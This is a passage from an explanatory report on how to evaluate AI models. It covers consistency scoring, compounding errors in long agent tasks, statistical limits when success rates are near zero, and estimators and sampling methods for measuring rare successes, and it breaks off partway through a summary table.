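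The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variations. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. To pass a family, a model has to answer each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4.

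They tested 18 models. The top five answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but on average they passed only 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly and passing 92.4% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon passed the fewest families of the five, at 80.5%, and the weakest of the 18 passed 18.6%. Stricter scoring widened the gap among the top five from two points to 12, without any harder questions. With 136 families, 12 points is roughly three standard errors, so the first and fifth models probably differ in reliability, though models with adjacent ranks may not.

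The drop from 97.8% to 92.4% may not be evidence that Astra is erratic. If Astra were like Elm, with a 97.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few places. A model like Fir could produce almost the same result. Failing 2.2% of 544 prompts means failing 12, and if those were always the same 12, each in a different family, the model would pass 91.2% of families without ever giving a different answer to the same prompt.

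Kelly and colleagues also report that the top five scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. By that description, a model gets credit even if it always fails one of the four variations. The gap between the two family measures therefore includes both inconsistent answers and variations the model always fails. Kelly and colleagues deliberately count both as unreliability, and both would frustrate a user, but they need different remedies. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would help Elm a great deal but wouldn't help Fir at all.

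The kinds of mistakes suggest that blind spots are an important part of the problem. Errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols, as one would expect if the model had misread the picture.

These failure rates do not apply to easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if such a failure would look absurd. A random sample of everyday questions would presumably produce far fewer mistakes. The questions are not trivial for people either. Four human raters tried each original prompt and averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than all five leading models. People might well do worse than the models too if asked for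 16 correct answers in a row.

### When the last few per cent matter

Whether these failures matter depends on the job. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates compound when an agent must complete many steps. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent with a chance p of getting each step right has a p^20 chance of finishing, the same formula as pass^k.

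| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 96% | 44% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

An improvement from 98% to 99.9% barely shows on a benchmark, but in the table it cuts the share of jobs an agent fails from a third to one in 50. It is also a large gain in ability when measured in odds, since the odds of success rise from 49 to 999. The table overstates the failure rate for agents that notice and repair their own mistakes, and understates it for those whose early mistakes cause later ones.

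For a company that wants to process invoices, the last 2% on a test of invoices therefore matters more than the first 2% on a test of research mathematics. A developer who replaces every benchmark with a harder one at 95% will stop measuring the progress that such customers care about most. It may be better to keep the easy tasks, correct their answer keys, write many more of them and require the model to pass them repeatedly.

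But a near-perfect score sometimes reflects mastery, as it may on *TheoPhysEval*. The problems were new, came from many branches of physics, and had not been chosen to suit or defeat AI. The contributors had used AI to help solve some of them, so a few answers could have leaked, but leaks are unlikely to explain 49 correct answers out of 50. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents now match world experts at well-defined calculations.

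A score near 100 per cent shows mastery only of what the test covers. Chandra and colleagues note that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a more tractable one when they get stuck. A physicist has to do both before there is a calculation to perform. Another 500 calculations of the same kind would measure the agents' accuracy more precisely but would not show whether agents were improving at the rest of the work.

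## Why can tasks that models almost never finish show progress that other tests miss?

If the S-shaped curve is right, an attempt at a task with a 1% success rate gives an evaluator no more information than an attempt at one with a 99% success rate, so there must be another reason to prefer nearly impossible tasks. The usual reasons are that small improvements add up over a long task, that a first success shows a model can do the task, that rare successes can already be useful, and that tasks too hard for current models will suit later ones. Each reason holds for some kinds of task but not for others.

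### Small errors compound

Suppose a model has to post 200 entries to a ledger, and one wrong entry spoils the accounts. As with the 20-step job earlier, a model that gets each entry right with probability p, independently of the others, gets all n right with probability:

completion rate = p^n

Raising p from 98% to 99% halves the error rate. How large the improvement looks depends on the length of the ledger.

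| Entries without a mistake | Completion at 98% per entry | Completion at 99% per entry | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 1.0 |
| 69 | 24.8% | 50.0% | 25.2 |
| 200 | 1.8% | 13.4% | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 0.004% | almost 0 |

When a model's accuracy on single ledger entries rises from 98% to 99%, a test of single entries shows a one-point gain, while the number of correct 200-entry ledgers rises more than sevenfold. The logarithm of the completion rate is n × ln p, where n is the number of entries and p is the accuracy on each. When errors are rare, ln p is close to minus the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly halves the logarithm and changes the completion rate to about its square root. In percentage points, the gain is largest at 69 entries and nearly disappears at 1,000, so a task can also be too long to show progress.

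Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task a model can complete with a chosen probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 34 steps without a mistake. At 99% accuracy, that length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. A developer who looks only at single-step accuracy may therefore think progress is slowing while the model is becoming able to finish much longer tasks.

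Compounding also makes the two ends of the scale unequally informative. If one unit of ability divides the error rate by 2.72 and c is the completion rate, the information from one attempt (the slope squared, divided by the variance) is c(ln c)²/(1 − c). This is 0.21 at a completion rate of 1% but only 0.01 at 99%, and it peaks at about 20%. If errors compound in this simple way, an attempt at the nearly hopeless task is about 21 times as informative as an attempt at the nearly mastered one.

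Marking 100 ledgers of 200 entries as entirely right or wrong gives a gap of 3.2 standard errors between 98% and 99% accuracy per entry, compared with 0.6 on 100 single entries. But those ledgers contain 20,000 entries, and marking each entry separately would give a gap of 8.2 standard errors, so an evaluator who can do that doesn't need whole-ledger tasks. If the chance of completing a ledger were exactly p^n, where p is the accuracy per entry and n is the number of entries, the evaluator could measure p and calculate that chance. Long tasks are worth using when nobody can mark the individual steps, or when models perform differently on steps inside a long task than on the same steps alone.

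### The same steps in a longer task

A model's accuracy can differ from one step of a task to the next. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no mistakes, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95% per turn.

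One cause was the models' own mistakes. The more false totals the researchers wrote into the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. In another test, leading reasoning models had to add up the numbers for many words in one turn. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could manage 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All three would presumably score close to 100% on adding two numbers.

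Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, compared identical steps in tasks of different lengths. Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. It got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A follow-up experiment traced most of this kind of drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A short test would have overestimated how well the model would do the same steps in a longer task.

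These exercises are artificial. The main evidence on more realistic work comes from METR, a research organisation that times people on software and research tasks and then gives the tasks to AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. An agent would then have a half-life, so one that finished half of all one-hour tasks would finish a quarter of two-hour tasks.

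Ord has since changed his mind. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton in which every model's failure rate appeared to fall as tasks got longer. If so, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life predicts.

However, the agents may not become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing on half of all tasks, and a 10% chance on the other half. It finishes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, well above the 25% expected from a one-hour half-life, even though its failure rate stays constant within each task. Zhao proves that curves like METR's cannot distinguish this mixture of easy and hard tasks from a real decline in the failure rate.

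### Mistakes that agents repair

The formula also assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recordings of agents using computers. The agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps.

If repaired errors do no lasting harm, only unrepaired errors compound. A model with 98% accuracy per step that repairs 55% of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.9%, so it completes 200 steps about 16% of the time instead of the 1.8% expected without repairs. Repair weakens the compounding argument, but it also gives evaluators another reason to use long tasks, because a test of single steps would not measure it. On tasks that both models attempted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. At 98% accuracy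 per step, that difference alone would raise the completion rate on a 200-step task from 10% to 24%.

In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Agents succeeded no more often when they repaired some errors than when they repaired none, as one would expect if a single remaining mistake is usually enough to make a task fail. This is only a correlation, since easy tasks may also produce errors that are easy to fix.

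Agents are more likely to repair a mistake when something draws attention to it. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when no error message prompted them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. In 72% of the 95 failed runs studied, the record contained evidence of the original mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, these figures don't show how often agents catch such mistakes in general.

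A task can also look long but contain few chances to fail. Arbuzov and Dong (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors in a model's output concentrate at a few critical points. If only ten of 200 steps are risky, the exponent should be ten. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, which studied tasks where agents type commands into a computer. Models could still pass 94% of the solvable machine-generated tasks when limited to three turns. Huang and colleagues then built 105 tasks in which each stage depends on what the previous one left behind, and none of six current models passed half of them.

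### What a first success proves

If a model cannot do a task, its success rate is zero, so a single pass shows that it can, provided the grader did not accept bad work, as graders sometimes do. A genuine pass also shows that the task is possible, which no number of failures could establish.

Near the top of the scale, one more pass is very weak evidence about a model's success rate. If an evaluator is unsure whether the rate is 98% or 99%, a pass barely favours 99%, because it is only 1.01 times as likely at that rate. If the choice is between 1% and 2%, a pass is twice as likely at 2%. Failures are informative near the top, since a failure is twice as likely at 98% as at 99%, and a single one refutes the claim that a model never makes mistakes. A mathematician who wonders whether AI can prove a certain kind of theorem should therefore watch for the first pass, while a bank that wants to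 leave payments to an agent should watch for the first failure.

A first success counts only for the arrangement that produced it. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. Earlier experiments had found that leading models could solve it with five or six disks but almost always failed with more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then built a system that made over a million moves without a mistake. It asked a model for each move separately and repeated the question until one answer led by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the vote is right with probability:

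1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, accepting a move once it leads by three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing a million-move game without error. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99%. The run refuted the claim that systems built from language models cannot carry out such long procedures. The researchers had divided the work into steps beforehand, so the run did not show that one model could do this unaided.

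### Many attempts and a cheap check

A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts can be useful if somebody can recognise the success. The chance of at least one pass in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and 300 attempts raise it to 95%. (This is pass@k again, and estimating it well for very rare successes takes some care.)

Suppose each attempt costs $2 and each check costs $1. The average cost of a success is then $3 divided by the success rate, which is $300 at 1% and $150 at 2%. Going from 98% to 99% lowers it only from $3.06 to $3.03. The first percentage point is the most valuable for this purpose, because it takes the model from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding.

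This argument holds only if attempts are easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof or test whether a password opens a file, but if an expert needs a day to judge each attempt, each success takes about 100 days of expert time at a 1% success rate. Voting can't replace checking, because Meyerson and colleagues' method works only if the right answer is the most common one, which it almost never is at a 1% success rate. Failed attempts must also be harmless, so the argument doesn't extend to tasks like sending emails, where an agent can't discard its mistakes as it can with bad proofs.

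The attempts must also be independent, and often they aren't. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which agents passed every attempt at a task or failed every one in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the outcomes had been independent. Suppose a model averages 1% on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks. If its success rate is 1% on each task, it will solve about 634 of them in 100 attempts per task. If it always passes ten tasks and never passes the rest, it will still solve only ten. The 63% figure therefore applies only when the model's success rate is 1% on the particular task, not just on average across the benchmark.

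### Tasks for the next generation

As models improve, a task with a success rate near zero should move into the informative part of the scale, while one already near 100% should stay outside it. How soon this happens depends on how success rates fall with task length. In the 2025 data that Ord used, time horizons doubled about every seven months. The table tracks a task that starts at 1% under three assumptions, with one that starts at 98% for comparison.

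| Doublings of the time horizon | From 1%, constant failure rate | From 1%, falling failure rate | From 1%, METR's curve | From 98%, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 98.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% | 4% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 56% | 27% | 7% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 75% | 42% | 14% | 99.9% |

The third column uses the rate of decline that Hamilton estimated for AI agents. METR's curve is the S-shaped curve applied to the logarithm of task length. When its slope roughly matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success.

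The hard task has far more room to rise in every column, but after two doublings its success rate could be anywhere from 4% to 32%. Ord reports that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than one based on a falling failure rate, and that there isn't enough data to tell which is right for very short or very long tasks. If METR's curve is right, the two ends of the scale are symmetrical again and the harder task loses its 21-fold advantage. An evaluator can be fairly confident that many tasks that now look hopeless will become useful for measuring progress, but not that this will happen within a year.

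There are still many tasks that recent agents almost never finish. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of everyday computer work, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and no model completed any that take more than 163 minutes. In July 2026, most models completed none of the 46 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), though their partial-credit scores differed. By October, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32 of the 77 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026). The second version has many new tasks, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of progress.

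### Which improvements matter?

Even if this arithmetic is correct, a benchmark may not measure the size of an improvement. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts and shrinks others. On FrontierMath, which the essay describes as a set of 300 problems, a 20-percentage-point jump could mean that a model had become much better at mathematics, or that it had learned one skill that unlocked 60 similar problems. The essay still accepts scores as a loose ranking and a way to record milestones, so its objection doesn't undermine the argument that first successes show progress.

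It weakens the compounding argument more. Halving the error rate raised the score by 1, 25 or 12 points depending on the length of the ledger, and none of those is the true size of the improvement. An evaluator could make almost any model's progress look dramatic or invisible by choosing the length.

The only good reason to prefer one task length over another is that it matches a job somebody wants done. For a firm whose ledgers have 200 entries, the rise from 1.8% to 13.4% in fully correct ledgers is a more relevant measure than the rise from 98% to 99% in correct entries. But if the firm needs 99% of its ledgers to be right, both models are useless to it, because it needs one that makes about one mistake in 20,000 entries. Someone searching for a counterexample to a conjecture, however, needs only one success, and the failures only use up computing time.

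The case for using tasks that models almost never finish is therefore strongest in work such as proving theorems or finding software flaws, where a computer can check the results. A first success there is itself a discovery, and a model that rarely succeeds can still be useful if it tries many times, whether or not errors compound.

In long clerical jobs, mistakes often go unnoticed, so testing whole jobs can reveal gains that testing single steps misses. But a 1% completion rate has little practical value when checking a ledger takes as long as writing it. Hardly any of the argument applies to short tasks such as answering customers' questions, because there are few steps over which errors can compound and nobody will ask 100 times and pick out the one good answer. A company that runs such a service learns more from counting the few remaining failures.

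## How can a success rate far below one per cent be measured?

A model that proves a theorem once in 100 attempts and one that proves it once in 1,000 would probably both score zero on a test that allows ten attempts. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs either many more attempts or a method that gets more information from failures.

### What zero successes prove

An evaluator who sees 100 failures in 100 attempts knows that the success rate is low, but not that it is zero. If the rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

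upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model fails every attempt at a task, the rule of three estimates the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate as 3 divided by the number of attempts. For 100 attempts, the limit is about 3%. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% would fail all 100 attempts about 90% of the time, so this result can't distinguish it from a model that never succeeds.

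| True success rate | Chance of no passes in 100 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one pass | Attempts for a standard error of a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last column is so much larger because a precise estimate takes about 100 passes, however rare they are.

The usual formula for error bars, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails at such low success rates. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), the standard error is zero when the score is zero, so the error bar disappears even though the true rate is still uncertain. The formula comes from the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when there are only a few passes. With one to three passes in 100 attempts, the error bar even includes negative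 success rates.

| 95% interval | No passes in 100 attempts | One pass in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −1.0% to 3.0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 5.4% |

The exact interval uses the true probability of each number of passes instead of the normal curve. Its upper limit for no passes is 3.6% rather than 3.0% because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

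Bowyer and colleagues simulated 100-question tests with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and found that the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The approximation does far worse when successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, 90% of 100-question runs have no passes, and each of those runs gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

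Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over exact intervals, which tend to be wider than necessary. This advice suits ordinary scores better than scores near zero. If the true rate is 0.1%, a single pass in 100 attempts puts the lower end of both recommended intervals above that rate, so they contain the true rate only about 90% of the time. The exact interval contains it more than 99% of the time, so an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should probably accept the extra width.

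### More attempts or more tasks?

These limits apply to a single task, or to attempts that each use a different task. They can badly mislead an evaluator who tries a few tasks many times. For example, a model that passes 10% of the time on one task in ten, and never on the others, has an average success rate of 1%. An evaluator who tries 1,000 tasks once each will almost certainly see some passes. If the evaluator instead tries ten tasks 100 times each, there is a 35% chance that the model can do none of them and all 1,000 attempts fail. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3%, less than a third of the true average.

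A similar problem limits what one well-known score of zero can show. In 2025, Epoch AI rated competition mathematics problems on a ten-point scale to see where leading models stopped succeeding. Several models solved more than 95% of the problems at each rating up to 5. No model solved any problem rated 9, the hardest rating tested, but only three problems had that rating. Two came from that year's American and international olympiads. Epoch AI added the third, from the 2024 international olympiad, because two seemed too few, and ran Google's Deep Think on it ten times.

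Ten failures put Deep Think's success rate on that one problem below 26%, with 95% confidence, but they are little evidence about other problems of the same difficulty. A model that could solve half of all such problems would still fail three random ones one time in eight. After three such failures, the 95% upper limit on the share a model could solve is 63%. Epoch AI acknowledged that it was assuming the three problems were not extremely idiosyncratic, but three would have been too few even if they were typical. Trying ten new problems once each would have given a better estimate for that difficulty level than trying one problem ten times.

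Making more attempts at each problem is the better way to tell whether a model can't solve it or just solves it unreliably. At rating 6, GPT-5 scored 69%, but it solved each of the four problems at least once in four attempts.

In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher took ten random problems that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 earlier attempts and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. It still solved none, which puts its success rate on each problem below about 2.2%. The result also suggests that, with 100 more attempts at each problem it had not yet solved, GPT-5 could solve at most about a quarter of them.

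### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the chance of at least one pass in k attempts. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An evaluator who has seen s passes in b attempts could substitute s/b for p, but the resulting estimate would be too low on average. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the estimate less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

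Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the standard unbiased estimator:

pass@k = 1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of b, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. If one of ten attempts passes, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Using s/b in the simple formula would give 41%.

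Pass@k also shows how unevenly a model's successes are spread. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight in the two runs combined. If it had the same 12.5% chance on every problem, two runs should have solved about 11. Four problems fell both times, where chance alone would predict about one. (The runs used different software, which could explain some of the differences between them.)

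The unbiased estimator of pass@k needs at least k attempts at each task, so it can't estimate pass@1,000 from 100 attempts. With exactly k attempts, it gives either 0 or 100% for each task, so only an average over many tasks is informative.

### Extrapolating from fewer attempts

Evaluators who can't run k attempts per task have to extrapolate from fewer, and the result depends most on the tasks with the fewest passes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. On a task with success rate p, each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt has failed by 1 − p, so that chance shrinks exponentially. If every task had a 50% success rate, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten attempts. But if success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten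 attempts and 1% after 100. The share falls more slowly in this case because the model solves the easy tasks quickly, and nearly all the later failures come from the hard ones.

Earlier experiments had found that the average often follows a power law:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−c)

Here a and c are constants. When pass@k is high, the left side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. If c is 0.3, halving that share takes about ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this pattern appears only when the distribution of success rates near zero also follows a power law, with a density proportional to p^(c − 1). They found this kind of distribution for small models on 128 mathematics problems and for leading models given 159 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt eventually worked on it, so it had no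 tail of very hard cases, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

A forecast of pass@k at large k depends on the tasks with the lowest success rates, where the data are thinnest. The most common method estimates pass@k at several small values of k, fits a straight line on logarithmic scales and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues object that all the points come from the same attempts, that some are much noisier than others, and that the pattern at small k may not hold at larger k. They instead assume that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and find the curve that makes the observed passes most probable. They also make each new attempt on one of the tasks with the fewest passes, because learning whether a task's success rate is 25% or 75% hardly affects a forecast of pass@1,000.

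To test the method, Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and eliciting harmful replies. In one comparison, they gave each method 10,000 attempts in total, or 50 to 100 per problem, and checked its forecasts against the full records. The straight-line forecasts were poor and sometimes exceeded 100%. Forecasts from Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier method, which fits a distribution more crudely, were consistently too low at large k. The new method's forecasts were the most accurate, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of its rivals'.

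In a simulation with 64 tasks and only 256 attempts in total, the typical error in pass@1,000 was 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for the earlier method. However, the test was very favourable to the newer method, because the simulated success rates were spread evenly, which is itself a beta distribution, and the true pass@1,000 was 99.9%.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. Under a beta distribution, no task has a success rate of exactly zero, so the fitted curve implies that the model will eventually solve everything. For example, a model might have no passes on 40 of 100 tasks after 100 attempts at each. If its success rate on each of the 40 is 0.01%, the chance of seeing no passes is 67%, and the model would solve about 25 of them in 10,000 attempts each. If the tasks are impossible, it will solve none. The data barely favour one explanation over the other, but the forecast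 for the whole benchmark is 85% under the first and 60% under the second. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a curve with a separate group of impossible tasks, but no curve can show whether the unsolved tasks are impossible or just very hard. They also couldn't check success rates below about 1 in 10,000, because they had only 10,000 attempts per problem.

### Partial credit, milestones and expert help

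Partial credit records some of what a model achieved before it failed, which is lost when only complete successes are counted. In *Memphis* (2026), a hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them raised the average output of a model called Sol from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps in a simulated lamp-making job. The 95% intervals were 0.0 to 2.6 and 7.4 to 11.2, so five simulated scenarios were enough to detect the difference. With a pass mark above Sol's best result, the success rate would have been zero both with and without the hint.

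No general formula converts partial credit into a probability of solving the whole task. In Epoch AI's olympiad data, one model earned half a point out of seven on a problem rated 9, for a largely incomplete solution that began in roughly the right direction. Epoch AI did not count this as meaningful progress, and a model could earn many such half-points and still be unable to complete a proof.

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate an agent's chance of completing a task. Their milestone method divides the task into stages, starts the agent at the beginning of each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the stages' success rates. If an agent passes each of four stages 20% of the time, its overall success rate is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. With 100 attempts at each stage, the standard error is about 41% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision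 by attempting the whole task would take about 3,700 attempts.

When an agent can't complete the stages either, the expert method measures how much help it needs. The model proposes several next steps, in descending order of the probability it assigns them, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. Picking option i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first option and 1/6 for the second.

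Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish to find the actual success rate, and made another 100 attempts at each milestone. The expert method used three runs per task, with 16 options at every step. These are some of the results:

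| Task | Complete attempts | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Solve a chain of puzzles | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates were accurate when an agent had to submit the right answer at every stage to pass. When only the final answer counted, the actual success rate was above the estimate's 97.5% upper limit on seven of the ten tasks. Agents sometimes skipped a milestone and still reached the right answer, and the method does not count those successes. The seven misses slightly overstate the problem, because two were by less than two percentage points and the "actual" rates were themselves estimates. More importantly, nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 25%. Only the program-modifying task resembled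 the rare successes the method was designed for. Its estimate was 30 times lower than the measured rate of 3%, though that rate came from just three passes.

The expert method's estimates were too low on all ten tasks because its formula halves the estimate even for a step that the model always gets right. Ten trivial steps therefore reduce the estimate about a thousandfold. Højmark and colleagues show that recalibration cannot fix this, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can give it the same help score as a hard one.

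Hints can help show why a model fails. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), they raised GPT-4o's average score on hard workplace tasks from 0.24 to 0.83, which suggests that planning was its main difficulty. However, the score with hints does not measure how often the model would find the plan without them.

Phuong and colleagues' third method uses a single human-written "golden" solution. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* dismisses the resulting estimates as lower bounds that may be many orders of magnitude too low, because there are usually countless other ways to complete a task.

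### When every milestone also gives zero

An agent may also fail at every milestone. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tests, two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated an upper limit on the success rate from such results. With 97.5% confidence, 40 failures at the whole task would put the success rate below 8.8%, while 40 failures divided among four milestones put it below 0.088^4, or about 0.006%.

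This gain depends on the assumption that the agent's chance at each milestone stays low even if it passed the earlier ones. If one hidden factor, such as whether the agent understood the software, decided all four milestones, passing one would mean passing them all, and the limit would go back to 8.8%.

The risk over many attempts also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that if every failure sent the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing would be guaranteed to stay below 1% for 185 attempts at individual milestones. If it kept the milestones it had passed, the guarantee would cover only ten attempts. Real agents can often save their work, so the figure of ten may be more relevant.

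### Sampling methods from physics and finance

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing from fields that already estimate rare events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of the methods Højmark and colleagues named. The method starts many responses at once and pauses them at checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event, then copies some from thinly populated groups and drops some from crowded ones. Each response has a probability weight, which the method adjusts so that copying and dropping don't change any group's total. The estimate is the combined weight of the responses that end in the event. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor, although poor grouping makes it noisy.

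In the main test, a small story-writing model produced toxic stories at a rate of about 1.2 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling of 14,336 stories would find none 84% of the time. The two most efficient versions of the new method gave an estimate of zero in only 3% and 6% of runs, and their averages over 40 runs were within 5% of the reference rate. But individual estimates varied widely, and these versions were only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that grouped partly written stories by their toxicity was less efficient than ordinary sampling. The reference rate is also uncertain, because it is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million.

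In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) got much larger gains from importance sampling. They trained a copy of a model to produce the rare event often, then weighted each result by how much less probable it was under the original model. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. However, 5% of the estimates for GPT-2 were wrong by a factor of about 16 or more. The events were also simple, such as certain word fragments appearing in a short text.

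Neither method is ready for long agent tasks. Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights and a training signal that points towards success, which is hard to supply for an unsolved task. Weighted ensembles would require an evaluator to copy the agent's whole working environment at each checkpoint. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also warns that finding one example of a rare event does not establish its probability, so a method that produces successes more often is useful for measurement only if it weights its samples correctly.

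### Cost, bias and the smallest rate

| Method | Cost | Bias | Smallest rate tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attempts | 3,000 attempts to see a 0.1% rate, 100,000 to measure it well | None | Depends on the budget |
| Extrapolating pass@k | Often under 100 attempts per task | Too high if some tasks are impossible | 1 in 10,000 |
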